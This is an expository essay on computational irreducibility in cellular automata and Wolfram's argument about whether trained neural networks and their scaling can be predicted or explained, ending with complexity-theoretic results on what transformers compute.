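# Computational irreducibility and the predictability of scaling in machine learning

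## Irreducible computation, trained networks and the kinds of prediction at stake

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its later state with much less computation than running the process step by step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of the software Mathematica, developed the idea in the 1980s while experimenting with very simple programs. He has since applied it to machine learning, arguing that training selects complicated computations that happen to perform the task, and that nobody should expect a general science to explain them.

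Large neural networks seem both to support and to contradict Wolfram's idea that some computations have no shortcut and must be run to learn their outcome. Nobody can tell how a language model will answer a new question by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it. But engineers can often forecast a large model's average error from a series of small ones before training it. Whether these two facts conflict depends on what irreducibility means, how much of it anyone has proved, and what exactly the engineers are forecasting.

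### Two cellular automata

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together, in steps, according to one fixed local rule. In the simplest kind, the "elementary" automata, the cells form a single row, each cell is white (0) or black (1), and its next colour depends only on its own colour and its two immediate neighbours' colours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. A rule's number is its eight outcomes read as a binary number, so rule 30 has the outcomes 00011110.

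Under rule 90 the new cell is left XOR right, where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Under rule 30 it is left XOR (centre OR right). From a single black cell the two rules give these rows:

```
step     rule 90       rule 30
 0          1             1
 1         101           111
 2        10001         11001
 3       1010101       1101111
 4      100000001     110010001
```

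The two rules look about equally simple to state, but anyone can compute a cell in rule 90 without simulating the earlier steps. Each cell is the XOR of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours, which is their sum modulo 2. The original black cell therefore contributes to the cell at position x and time t once for every path of t left or right moves from 0 to x. Such a path needs (t+x)/2 moves to the right, so the number of paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+x)/2). The cell is black if that number is odd, and white if it is even or if t+x is odd and no path exists.

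By a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas, C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1, so there is no need to compute the enormous binomial coefficient. For t = 6 and x = 2, n is 6 (110 in binary) and k is 4 (100), so the cell is black. At step one million, finding the color of a cell takes a comparison of 20 binary digits, whereas a simulation down to that row takes about a trillion cell updates. Other rules of the same family have similar formulas. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives the one for rule 60, which is also a binomial coefficient modulo 2.

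Nobody has found anything comparable for rule 30. Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), traces the difference to a single term. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, rule 30 is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Without the product qr it would be rule 150, which can be treated with ordinary algebra much like rule 90. The product makes the effect of one cell depend on the colour of the cell next to it, so counting paths separately and adding them up no longer works. As far as Wolfram can tell, composing the rule with itself to jump several steps ahead only produces longer and longer expressions.

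Parts of the rule 30 triangle are orderly. The diagonals on both sides eventually repeat, and Nersissian proves that their periods grow without limit for diagonals deeper inside the triangle. Wolfram uses the term "pockets of reducibility" for features like these, which a shortcut can predict even though the process as a whole seems to have none. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he claims that every irreducible process has infinitely many such pockets, and that science is possible because scientists look for them.

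### What the definition says and where it is loose

Wolfram set out irreducibility in papers of 1984 and 1985 and at length in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). In the 2019 essay he describes irreducible systems as those for which there is "no way to significantly reduce the amount of computational work" needed to determine their behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, explain more concretely that no algorithm can find the state of such a system after a million time steps faster than working through all million steps.

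That definition is not quite exact, and Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) examine its difficulties in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. If irreducibility meant that every method must pass through exactly the same states as the process, someone could run a slightly altered copy, correct the result at the end, and claim to have refuted irreducibility without saving any work. So the definition has to allow for methods that follow nearly the same path, and specify what "nearly" means. Zwirn and Delahaye offer a formal definition and prove that if a process satisfies it, no method can compute the process's nth state faster than simulation.

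A standard theorem about Turing machines (the mathematical model of a computer as a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape) shows that a designer can cut the running time of almost any machine by any constant factor by making the machine more elaborate. A saving of half, or of 99 percent, therefore doesn't count against irreducibility, which depends on how the work grows with the number of steps. For the same reason, the definition can't be applied to a single finite task. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for giving the colour of one particular cell at one particular step simply prints the answer. Someone still has to find that answer first. Nersissian makes a related distinction for formulas, noting that one that is quick to evaluate may have taken a lot of work to construct, and that a true shortcut must take little work both to construct and to evaluate.

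The definition also concerns the full state of the process. Even when the full state is irreducible, it may be possible to answer a narrower question, such as whether most cells are black, with little computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld made this point about physics, and the case of neural networks depends largely on it.

Wolfram expects irreducibility nearly everywhere because of what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple carry out computations of equivalent sophistication. A scientist or an AI predicting such a process is also carrying out a computation. Wolfram argues that because this computation is at most equally sophisticated, it can't systematically reach the outcome in fewer steps than the process itself.

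The principle is a hypothesis supported by suggestive examples, and irreducibility follows from it less directly than it seems to. If equal sophistication means the ability to compute the same things, it does not imply equal speed. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a string of letters is a palindrome. A one-tape Turing machine needs a number of steps that grows as the square of the string's length, while a two-tape machine needs a number proportional to the length, even though both kinds of machine can compute everything that any computer can.

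### What is proved and what is conjectured

The best-supported case among the elementary automata is rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. His proof exploits moving structures in the rule 110 pattern that keep their shape, and assembles them into the working parts of a system already known to be universal. (Rule 30 shows no such modular parts, and Wolfram doubts that anyone could prove it universal by the same sort of engineering, though he believes that it is.)

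The universality of rule 110 alone left room for a shortcut in predicting it. The earlier constructions simulated Turing machines with exponential overhead, so a very long run of rule 110 might contain only a short useful computation, and a predictor could perhaps have skipped the rest. Neary and Woods (2006) showed in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that rule 110 simulates Turing machines with only polynomial overhead, and that predicting t steps of it is therefore P-complete.

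A problem is P-complete if a computer can solve it in a time bounded by some power of its size, and if an easy translation turns every other such problem into it. If many processors working in parallel could solve one P-complete problem in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size, then every problem in P would have such a shortcut. Most complexity theorists conjecture that P-complete problems have no such shortcut (P ≠ NC), but nobody has proved this, and the result on rule 110 supports irreducibility only if they are right. Wolfram, in *P completeness*, a note in *A New Kind of Science*, suspects that rules 30 and 110 both lie outside NC, but says that nobody knows how to prove it. Even if the conjecture is true, it excludes only the very large savings that rule 90 allows, and a parallel method that needed the square root of t steps would still be compatible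 with it.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove one limit without relying on a conjecture. They use the time hierarchy theorem, a basic result on what extra computing time makes possible, to show that no method can speed up a universal Turing machine on all programs by more than a factor of about the square of a logarithm. This worst-case limit guarantees that some programs have no shortcut, but it does not establish whether a particular run is one of them.

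Authors in this field differ in what they say follows from universality. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) calls it straightforward to prove that any computation capable of universality must be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld likewise infer that rule 110 is irreducible because it is universal, and add that they know of no other elementary rule with such a proof. Wolfram is more careful in the 2019 essay, where he writes that universality concerns the existence of starting rows that reproduce a given computation and implies nothing about any particular row. He is surely right, since rule 110 stays white forever when started from an all-white row, and no one needs to simulate it to know that. The usual complexity classes don't help with a single run either, because they classify problems over all inputs, whereas irreducibility still makes sense for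 one fixed starting state, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out.

So the most familiar case, rule 30 started from a single black cell, needs a separate argument. In October 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below that cell.

He asked whether the column ever becomes periodic. It doesn't in the first billion steps, and Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic, which leaves open whether one can. Das (2022) claimed an analytical solution in *Rule 30*, but Condrey's September 2026 preprint, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, still treats the question as open. Condrey settles only a small part of it, proving that no column ever settles permanently on one colour if the pattern starts from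 a finite, non-empty set of black cells. The preprint doesn't resolve whether a column can end up alternating between two colours.

Wolfram also asked whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. Among the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, but nobody has proved that the ratio of black to white cells approaches one. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that each colour has a probability of exactly one half when the starting row is random, but states that this implies nothing about a starting row with a single black cell.

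The remaining question, about irreducibility, is whether computing the nth cell of the column takes an effort at least proportional to n. Direct simulation takes on the order of n² cell updates, so a much faster method could exist even if the answer is yes, and Wolfram acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. He strongly suspects that the answer is yes. He has looked for regularities with statistical tests and tried to train a neural network to find a shortcut, both without success. But failed searches are weak evidence about all possible programs, and mathematicians have very few techniques for proving that a computation must take many steps. The irreducibility of rule 30 is still a conjecture, though a plausible one after four decades of failed attempts to find a shortcut.

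### Four things to predict about a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total and passes the result to the units of the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. Each step measures the network's average error, called the loss, on a batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions. This procedure is called gradient descent. A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually came next, which is higher when the model gave them lower probabilities. A token's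 surprisal is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand.

Training resembles running a cellular automaton because both repeat a simple update many times, with each state depending on the last. This resemblance is a reason to suspect that training is irreducible, but it doesn't prove it, since rule 90 also repeats a simple update many times and is reducible. "Predicting the network" could also mean at least four different things.

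Prediction could mean working out all the final weights from the starting weights and the data. For a large network, the only known general method is to carry out the training. This is the closest parallel to predicting a distant row of rule 30, and irreducibility is very plausible here. But hardly anyone needs this prediction. Another seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights) would have led to different weights, and people care about weights only for what the network does with them.

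A second target is a single output, the network's response to one particular input. Anyone with the trained weights can get this by running the network, which takes far less computation than training. An interesting prediction would take less still, for example by using an account of the network's mechanism from which a person could work out the answer. The looseness of the definition matters here because irreducibility in the strict sense applies only to processes that can go on without end, while a network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations for each token. One can ask about ever longer outputs or ever larger networks, but for one network and one input the reasonable question is whether any description much smaller than the network gives the same answer.

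The aggregate loss, by contrast, is an average over a great many tokens. Rule 30 shows that such an average can be predictable even when the individual values are not. Anyone would expect about half of the second billion cells in its centre column to be black, but nobody can predict the colour of a given cell without something like the full computation. This expectation is extrapolated from data, not proven, and it doesn't help predict individual cells. Wolfram notes that even if one colour turned out to be slightly favoured, this would at best speed up the computation by a constant factor.

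So a process with irreducible detail can have a predictable average, but the parallel with rule 30 explains only part of why a network's loss is predictable. Averaging over many tokens explains why the measured loss has little noise. It doesn't explain why the loss falls by a regular amount each time engineers make the network larger, a pattern that has no counterpart in a fair coin.

*Can AI Solve Science?* describes an experiment in which Wolfram trained a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 weights to continue the pattern of a cellular automaton, using 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. The network improved with training, and its loss occasionally dropped quite suddenly. Its continuations were basically right in the simple regions of the pattern but only roughly right in the complicated ones, where errors grew once a continuation went slightly off track. The loss, as an average,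 showed that the network was improving but not which cells it still got wrong.

The last target is whether the next model will have a particular ability, such as multiplying four-digit numbers or finding a security flaw in a program. Researchers test this with a downstream task, which they score separately from the loss. Like the loss, the score is an average, but it covers a narrow set of problems and often gives no credit for nearly correct answers. A fall in the loss may come from thousands of slightly better guesses at common words or from one new skill that matters in a few places, and nobody can tell which from the loss alone.

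## Wolfram's experiments with minimal learning systems and the argument he draws from them

Wolfram's evidence for irreducibility in machine learning consists mostly of pictures of very small systems. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), he removes one feature of neural networks after another and checks whether what remains can still learn. He starts with an ordinary network of about 100 adjustable values, which learns a function of one number that jumps between 0 and 1. The network still works after he rounds its weights to a limited set of levels. It can also learn the function when each unit receives input from at most two others, so dense wiring doesn't seem to be essential either. He then stops using continuous numbers altogether.

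### Rule arrays and training by mutation

Wolfram arrives at the rule array, a cellular automaton in which the rule, usually one of two, can vary from cell to cell and from step to step. The choice of rules plays the same role as the weights in a neural network. Even a 10-by-10 array with two rules has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try them all.

Wolfram trains these arrays by mutation. He switches the rule at one randomly chosen position, runs the array again and measures how far the result is from the goal. He undoes the switch if this error has risen and otherwise keeps it, even if the error is unchanged. He then repeats the process at another random position.

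Wolfram's first rule-array experiment uses two elementary rules, 4 and 146. Under rule 4, a black cell survives only if both its neighbours are white, and no white cell ever turns black. Under rule 146, a cell becomes black if all three cells above it were black, or if only the left or only the right one was. The row starts with a single black cell, and the goal is a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps before every cell is white. Mutation easily finds arrays that produce such a pattern.

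A person could also solve the problem by hand. If every position has rule 4, the black cell stays in place forever. If one position directly below it has rule 146 instead, the cell turns white at that step, rule 4 keeps its neighbours white, and the pattern ends. Wolfram points out that this one change is enough, but that mutation normally doesn't find it. A few of his runs reach simple solutions after a handful of mutations. Most end in a complicated pattern, which differs from run to run and seems to die out at step 50 by coincidence.

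He gets similar results with even simpler systems. In an And/Xor array, each cell has only two inputs, and its rule is either And (1 if both inputs are 1) or Xor (1 if exactly one input is 1). In one run aimed at a pattern lasting exactly 30 steps, he tried 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the final array. The pattern's lifetime stayed the same for long stretches while mutations accumulated, and then jumped.

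Wolfram also trained an array to compute the numerical function from his opening example. The position of one black cell in the top row stands for the input, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row stands for the answer. After 50,000 mutations the array came close to the right answer across the training examples. Other random sequences of mutations led to different arrays, nearly all of which computed the function accurately. He could not identify a mechanism in any of them.

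He then ran the trained array on every possible top row, including rows with several black cells, which were not used in training. The most common outcome was an all-white bottom row. The next most common were the two correct output positions, for 0 and 1, so the array often assigned unfamiliar inputs to one of the answers it had learned. But small changes to a top row could switch the outcome, and the changes that did so followed no simple pattern.

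The same kind of training worked on other tasks. Wolfram trained rule arrays to compress blocks of cells through a narrow bottleneck and restore them with reasonable probability. He also built a small, discrete version of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. After training by mutation, it continued a sine curve far beyond its training data, but it couldn't correctly continue a more complicated curve.

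### Steepest descent and random mutation

Mutation wastes a lot of effort, so Wolfram also tried a more systematic method. Before each step, he tested every possible single switch and then made the one that reduced the error most. This resembles gradient descent, but it is slow in a rule array. An n-by-n array has n² positions to test, and each test requires updating n² cells, so one training step takes about n⁴ operations.

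On the lifetime problem, the method started from an array with the same rule everywhere and slowly reached a solution that Wolfram calls very "mechanical". It failed on the numerical function because, from almost any starting array, it quickly got stuck at a point that no single switch could improve. Random mutation had repeatedly found solutions for that function.

Wolfram attributes the success of random mutation to irreducibility. He argues that because changes in a complicated system have effectively random effects, there will almost always be some way out of a dead end. But switches that don't change the error offer a simpler explanation for at least part of this success. His mutation procedure never accepts a worse array, so it can't immediately improve an array that no single switch would improve. It can accept neutral switches, though, and a series of these may lead to an array that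 can be improved. Wolfram's maps of the arrays show regions where switches have no effect. Neutral switches don't require irreducibility, since an orderly system can also have parts that don't affect the answer.

### Readable and unreadable solutions to the same task

Wolfram compared systematic search with mutation on Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. Both And and Xor return 0 when their inputs are 0, so an And/Xor array can compute only functions that return 0 when every input is 0. There are 128 such functions of three inputs, including the cellular automaton rules 30 and 110. Wolfram searched systematically for the smallest array that computes each one, and the hardest seem to need 15 elements. Mutation also found working arrays for the functions he tried, though not always the smallest.

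He then built an array for rule 30 as an engineer might. He translated the formula p + q + r + qr into one And and three Xors, and laid these out in the grid with routes for passing values between them. Anyone with the plan can follow how this array works. It is larger than the arrays that mutation finds, and considerably larger than the smallest arrays for rule 30, but those smaller arrays have no visible structure that reveals what they compute. Wolfram says the same is typical of many other systems, such as sorting networks, which put a list in order through a fixed series of comparisons.

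The difference in readability is real, but it has little to do with irreducibility in this example. A function of three inputs has only eight possible input rows, so a table of eight outcomes can record everything that a 15-element array does, and looking up an answer takes less work than running the array. The array is still hard to understand because nobody can divide it into parts with recognisable purposes.

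### The argument and the exception

Wolfram draws a general conclusion about machine learning from these experiments. His argument has three premises:

1. **The selection premise:** training picks out computations that happen to work and does not build orderly mechanisms.
2. **The irreducibility premise:** the computations that training picks out are typically computationally irreducible.
3. **The no-explanation premise:** an irreducible computation has no general high-level explanation worth having.

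Wolfram concludes that there will be no traditional general science of machine learning, by which he means something like a mathematical theory of how trained systems work. People can trace every step of a trained network, but he thinks they usually won't find an explanation of why those steps give the right answer. He still expects some general knowledge, such as which kinds of computation training can find, to come from "ruliology", his name for the experimental study of what simple programs do.

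Wolfram compares a trained system to a wall built from stones that happened to be lying around, fitted together as well as possible, rather than from bricks shaped to fit. The only explanation for the stone wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones available.

Wolfram also derives a trade-off between computational power and understandability. People can know in advance what a system will do only if they make it computationally reducible. This rules out the richest use of computation, which requires irreducible behaviour that people can't fully foresee. He doubts that machine learning could have had its successes if training had been restricted to understandable solutions. He thinks the trade-off explains why strong guardrails on language models seem to make them less capable.

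Wolfram allows one exception, which he calls a loophole. He expects some pockets of reducibility to become more obvious as the number of components grows, just as a gas behaves smoothly despite the irregular motion of its molecules. He notes that aggregate measures of large machine learning systems, such as training curves, are routinely smooth. The error in his own small arrays falls in jumps instead. But he doubts that the smooth curves reveal much about how a large system processes information, and he compares them to an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity. He argues that a science of machine learning would need pockets of reducibility that concern "things we can measure, and care about".

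This broad exception includes the loss of a large model, which developers can measure and care about. Some researchers now propose a science of "learning mechanics" based on regularities of this kind. Wolfram's conclusion is therefore mainly about mechanisms, and he leaves open how much a science of aggregates could achieve. The publisher's summary of the essay's 2025 e-book edition is more cautious than his original conclusion, saying only that the field "may never yield a simple unifying theory".

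### Complicated pictures and irreducible computations

Wolfram writes that training ends up using "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes", but he doesn't prove that any trained array is irreducible. His expectation comes from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. In practice, he decides whether a process is simple enough to be an exception mostly by looking at a picture of it.

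Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, described a similar gap in *Book Review*, his 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science*. Wolfram had presented a small Turing machine that takes exponential time to solve a problem, and no machine with at most four states solves it faster. But it was a conjecture that no machine of any size could do substantially better. Similarly, Wolfram's search for minimal rule arrays shows that no smaller And/Xor array computes the function, but a different kind of computation might still get the answer with less work.

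There is also no agreed test for irreducibility in a finished array, and *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that Wolfram does not formalise the concept exactly. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility can depend on how a problem is represented. If so, a picture of individual cells may make a process look less predictable than it is. Wolfram's first array uses two rules, and for one of them, rule 146, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-grained description that is much easier to predict.

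Wolfram's own work provides some of the best evidence against judging complexity by eye. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), he searched for simple programs that perform a stated task and looked at how they do it. Among Turing machines with three states and two colours, 8,934 correctly add 1 to any number. The behaviour of some of these at first looks "almost absurdly complex", but when he compressed the pictures of it, he found a regular nested pattern.

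He also studied three-colour cellular automata that start with a block of n coloured cells and should end with 2n. One of them produces a complicated pattern that takes about 9n steps to settle, with random-looking variation. Wolfram found an argument that it always doubles the input. The pattern has a boundary that either stays in place or moves left, so it can't spread. Inside the boundary the cells follow elementary rule 122, under which a pattern never dies out completely once it contains a black cell. The boundary could stop for good only if the pattern inside it died out, so the boundary must eventually consume the whole pattern.

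Wolfram can reply that requiring a proof is too strict, since the irreducibility of rule 30 is also plausible without one. He can also say that a proof about doubling shows only a pocket of reducibility and doesn't let us predict every cell along the way.

That second reply makes the irreducibility premise much harder to test. If any regularity that researchers find in a network counts as a pocket, no discovery can refute the claim that the network is irreducible. The reply also makes the premise less important in practice, because people who want to understand a network need to know how many useful pockets it has, and they can't learn that from the premise alone.

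### Whether an irreducible computation can have an explanation

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), a paper that compares language models with models of the brain, offers a different argument for the irreducibility premise. A system that has learned to solve a problem probably uses the method that takes the least effort. If a simulation could approximate the system's behaviour with less effort, the system would have learned to run that simulation instead. The method it learned should therefore have no easy shortcut.

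The argument depends on the assumption that training favors computations with fewer operations, but ordinary training optimizes for low error. A standard network of fixed size also performs the same number of operations whether or not a shorter method exists. Wolfram's experiments are further evidence against the assumption. Mutation usually did not find the one-element solution to the 50-step problem, and the arrays it produced for Boolean functions were not always the smallest possible.

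Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't support the no-explanation premise. *The Dragon Hatchling* gives the example of electrons moving through a network of resistors. A learning system that had to predict the currents would use something like Ohm's law and solve the resulting equations, rather than follow each electron. That method may require the least computation, and it is also the one engineers understand best. A computation can therefore have a clear explanation even when there is no significantly faster way to get the result. The explanation tells people why the steps produce the right result, but they may still have to carry out those steps.

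The same distinction weakens the trade-off between power and understandability, because people often know a general fact about a program without knowing its next output. Someone who understands long multiplication knows that a calculator will multiply correctly, but still needs it to find a particular product. Similarly, the final result of Wolfram's doubling automaton is guaranteed, although its intermediate steps look irregular. Wolfram accepts that such cases exist. He asks in the 2026 essay what the point of running a program would be if people could completely foresee what it will do, but he also says that programs often contain a "spark of computational irreducibility" that is controlled well enough for them to do what people want.

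His better point is that partial understanding can give false confidence. He found a four-state Turing machine that correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62, but returns 72 for 63. Someone who had tested it on the first 60 numbers and worked out a plausible account of how it carries digits would have been wrong about it. A researcher who finds a mechanism in a neural network faces the same risk on inputs that nobody has tried. This is a good reason to be careful about guarantees, but it doesn't show that the mechanism doesn't exist.

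### What different goals select

Wolfram supports the selection premise partly by pointing out that different runs solve the same problem in different ways, as if each had found its own coincidence. This variety supports the premise only if the individual solutions lack a mechanism, since ten engineers might also design ten different clocks, each with a mechanism that the others could understand. Whether the solutions lack one seems to depend on what the systems are trained to do.

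*Emergent Models* (Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues, 2026), three of whose five authors are affiliated with the Wolfram Institute, provides a useful comparison. It describes four-colour cellular automata evolved to do simple arithmetic. A red cell's position stands for the input, and the automaton runs until at least half of its coloured cells are blue. The position of the rightmost red cell is then the answer. The search adjusted 60 entries of the update rule and 10 cells of the starting row, which together hold only 140 bits of information. It scored candidates mainly on their final answers and did not reward orderly intermediate steps.

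Training used only numbers up to 30, but for five functions of one number, every run gave exactly the right answer on test inputs up to 1,000. One of these functions was the remainder after division by 4, and another doubled odd numbers and left even numbers unchanged. A rule that fit about 30 examples by coincidence would be very unlikely to hold for hundreds of larger numbers.

The diagrams of the successful automata typically show what Bocchese and colleagues call "regular and interpretable geometric patterns". In their example for the remainder function, the red marker repeatedly moves four cells to the left until it reaches the position of the answer and the automaton halts. Different runs used different geometric strategies, so the mechanisms were varied as well as readable. The automata did poorly at multiplying two numbers, with accuracy below 20 percent even on the training examples.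 Bocchese and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was too little training, the way they encoded the numbers, or the automaton itself.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with Wolfram's arrays. A pattern that has to last 50 steps from one starting cell must meet only one condition, and many arrays can produce such a pattern by accident. An automaton that has to find the remainder for every number up to 30 must meet about 30 conditions with the same few bits, and a general method may be the easiest way to do that. The architecture may also matter. Bocchese and colleagues suggest that their automata extend to larger numbers because the same rule applies everywhere, whereas a rule array can have a different rule at each position.

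Wolfram reached a related conclusion in later experiments, described in *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025). He evolved four-colour cellular automata to produce three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow in their fiftieth row. One run reached this goal exactly, after about 4,000 mutations. Its early patterns were complicated, but they gradually became almost completely simple. Across many runs, the rules that came closest to the goal tended to have what Wolfram calls "patches of mechanism", along with areas that still looked irreducible.

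He then required only that all four colours be equally common after 50 steps. Some automata kept the colours equal at every step, while others reached equality at step 50 and lost it immediately afterwards. Nearly all were fragile, and changing one cell typically spoiled the result. When Wolfram also altered cells during the evolution and kept only mutations that survived these disturbances too, the exact solutions were often simple. He concluded that requiring a robust, exact solution "forces out" irreducibility.

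This substantially qualifies the selection premise. Training may well pick out accidents when the goal is loose, but Wolfram's results suggest that it favours mechanisms when a solution has to be exact and withstand disturbances. He still makes the wider claim in the July 2026 essay, where he writes that machine learning puts together "lumps of irreducible computation" and that the result is, "with overwhelming probability", not an understandable mechanism. The two positions are compatible if neural networks are more like his loose cases. A language model only has to make good guesses, and Wolfram argues that it is easier to find a lump of computation that roughly fits a task than one that fits it exactly. But the model has to make those guesses across very varied text, so an accident that helps with one sentence is of little use. His experiments don't show which of these factors matters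 more.

### From small arrays to large networks

Gradient descent changes all of a network's weights slightly at each step, whereas each of Wolfram's mutations replaces one rule. In his lifetime experiments, steepest descent from a uniform array found a mechanical solution to a kind of problem that random mutation mostly solved in opaque ways. This suggests that the training method could affect which solutions are found, though the starting array may have mattered as much.

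Wolfram has two replies. First, the conventionally trained networks at the start of his essay also have internal values that look complicated, even in the sparsely connected version that is easy to draw. Second, he sketches a discrete counterpart to the calculus behind gradient descent. Instead of taking a derivative, he checks whether flipping one input would flip the output. For rule 30, flipping the left cell always changes the result, while flipping the centre cell changes it only if the right cell is white. He can work backwards from the output through these relations to estimate which switches would help, without testing each one. The estimates are close to the results of direct tests but not identical. This makes the two kinds of training less different than they seem, but he doesn't show that they lead to equally opaque solutions.

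Bocchese and colleagues also found that unpredictable effects can make training harder. In one experiment they kept the rule of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, and searched only for starting patterns that would add or subtract a small number. Random guessing did about as well as evolutionary search. Small changes to a starting pattern didn't tend to produce small changes in the result, so a good candidate was little help in finding a better one. This complicates Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is what makes adaptive training succeed. Some unpredictability may help a search escape dead ends, but if every small change has an unpredictable effect, the search can't use good candidates to find better ones.

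Wolfram's arrays are also tiny compared with a language model, which limits what they can show about one. In his comparison of arrays for rule 30, the readable one needed more room than the opaque ones, and a network with billions of weights has room for orderly mechanisms that wouldn't fit into a minimal array. Wolfram can reply that if such simple systems already behave in complicated ways, there is no reason to expect larger ones to be simpler. Researchers can't tell from rule arrays alone whether training uses the extra room well. They have to examine trained networks, and in some of them they have found mechanisms that people can understand.

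## What is known about the computation inside trained networks

Theorists have proved how much a language model can compute before it produces a token. Other researchers have trained networks on tasks of known difficulty, or have analyzed the insides of trained networks to see how they get their answers.

### What one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of their input into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention combines information from different positions, giving more weight to those that score as relevant. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a model with 100 layers does about 100 rounds of work to produce a token, however long the input is. Each round takes more computation when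 the input is longer.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this observation. They assumed that for an input of n tokens, the network stores each number with about log n bits of precision, enough to point to any position in the input. They proved that circuits from a class called TC⁰ can then reproduce a single pass through the network. These circuits consist of simple logic gates and gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, but the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay the same length however long the input is.

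The TC⁰ limit on transformers doesn't depend much on numerical precision. Chiang (2024) obtained it in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* even for precision far beyond practical use. The limit is also essentially tight, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), because transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ if their lists of numbers may grow longer with the input.

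Neary and Woods showed that predicting t steps of the cellular automaton rule 110 is P-complete. If a transformer of fixed depth could do this in one pass for every t, all P-complete problems would have fast parallel solutions, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. Merrill and Sabharwal draw the same conclusion for other P-complete problems, such as solving systems of linear equations. They suggest a general trade-off, in which the parallel design that makes huge models practical to train also limits what one pass can compute.

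The theorem has major limits, though. It concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a real transformer may still solve every case it is given in practice. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that the theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output.

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its next input, so the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. Steps that grow in number only as the logarithm of the input's length add little or nothing. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input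 one symbol at a time. If it can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each step of the machine. A transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, looks for the last time the machine was at that position, and reads what it wrote there. This construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

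Irreducibility applies naturally to a chain of thought because the chain can keep getting longer. With enough tokens, a suitable transformer could simulate rule 110 step by step, so a method that quickly predicted the end of every possible chain of thought would also predict rule 110. But this is a worst-case result, like the universality of rule 110, and it doesn't show that any particular chain lacks a shortcut. For example, several pages of routine arithmetic are easy to predict despite their length.

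A single pass can't run longer, so the question is still whether much less computation would give the same answers. The theorems can't settle this. If a table lists a random answer for every possible input, looking up an answer takes almost no time, but nothing much shorter than the table could reproduce its answers. A trained network might similarly be shallow and fast but impossible to summarise. Whether real networks are like this depends on the functions that training produces.

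### Shortcuts to automata

Suppose a lamp is initially off, and each 1 in a sequence switches it while each 0 leaves it unchanged. A person can find out whether the lamp is on after 100 symbols by following all 100 steps, or by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. A transformer can use the counting method in a single layer, because attention can add up contributions from all positions at once.

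*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that reproduces all the states of an automaton on an input of T symbols, with a depth that grows more slowly than T. The paper proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only as the logarithm of T.

One can treat each symbol as a small table that lists the next state for every possible current state, instead of tracking the state itself. Two neighbouring tables can be combined into one that covers both symbols, and the resulting tables can be combined in pairs again. After seven rounds, a single table covers all 100 symbols, and looking up the starting state in it gives the final state.

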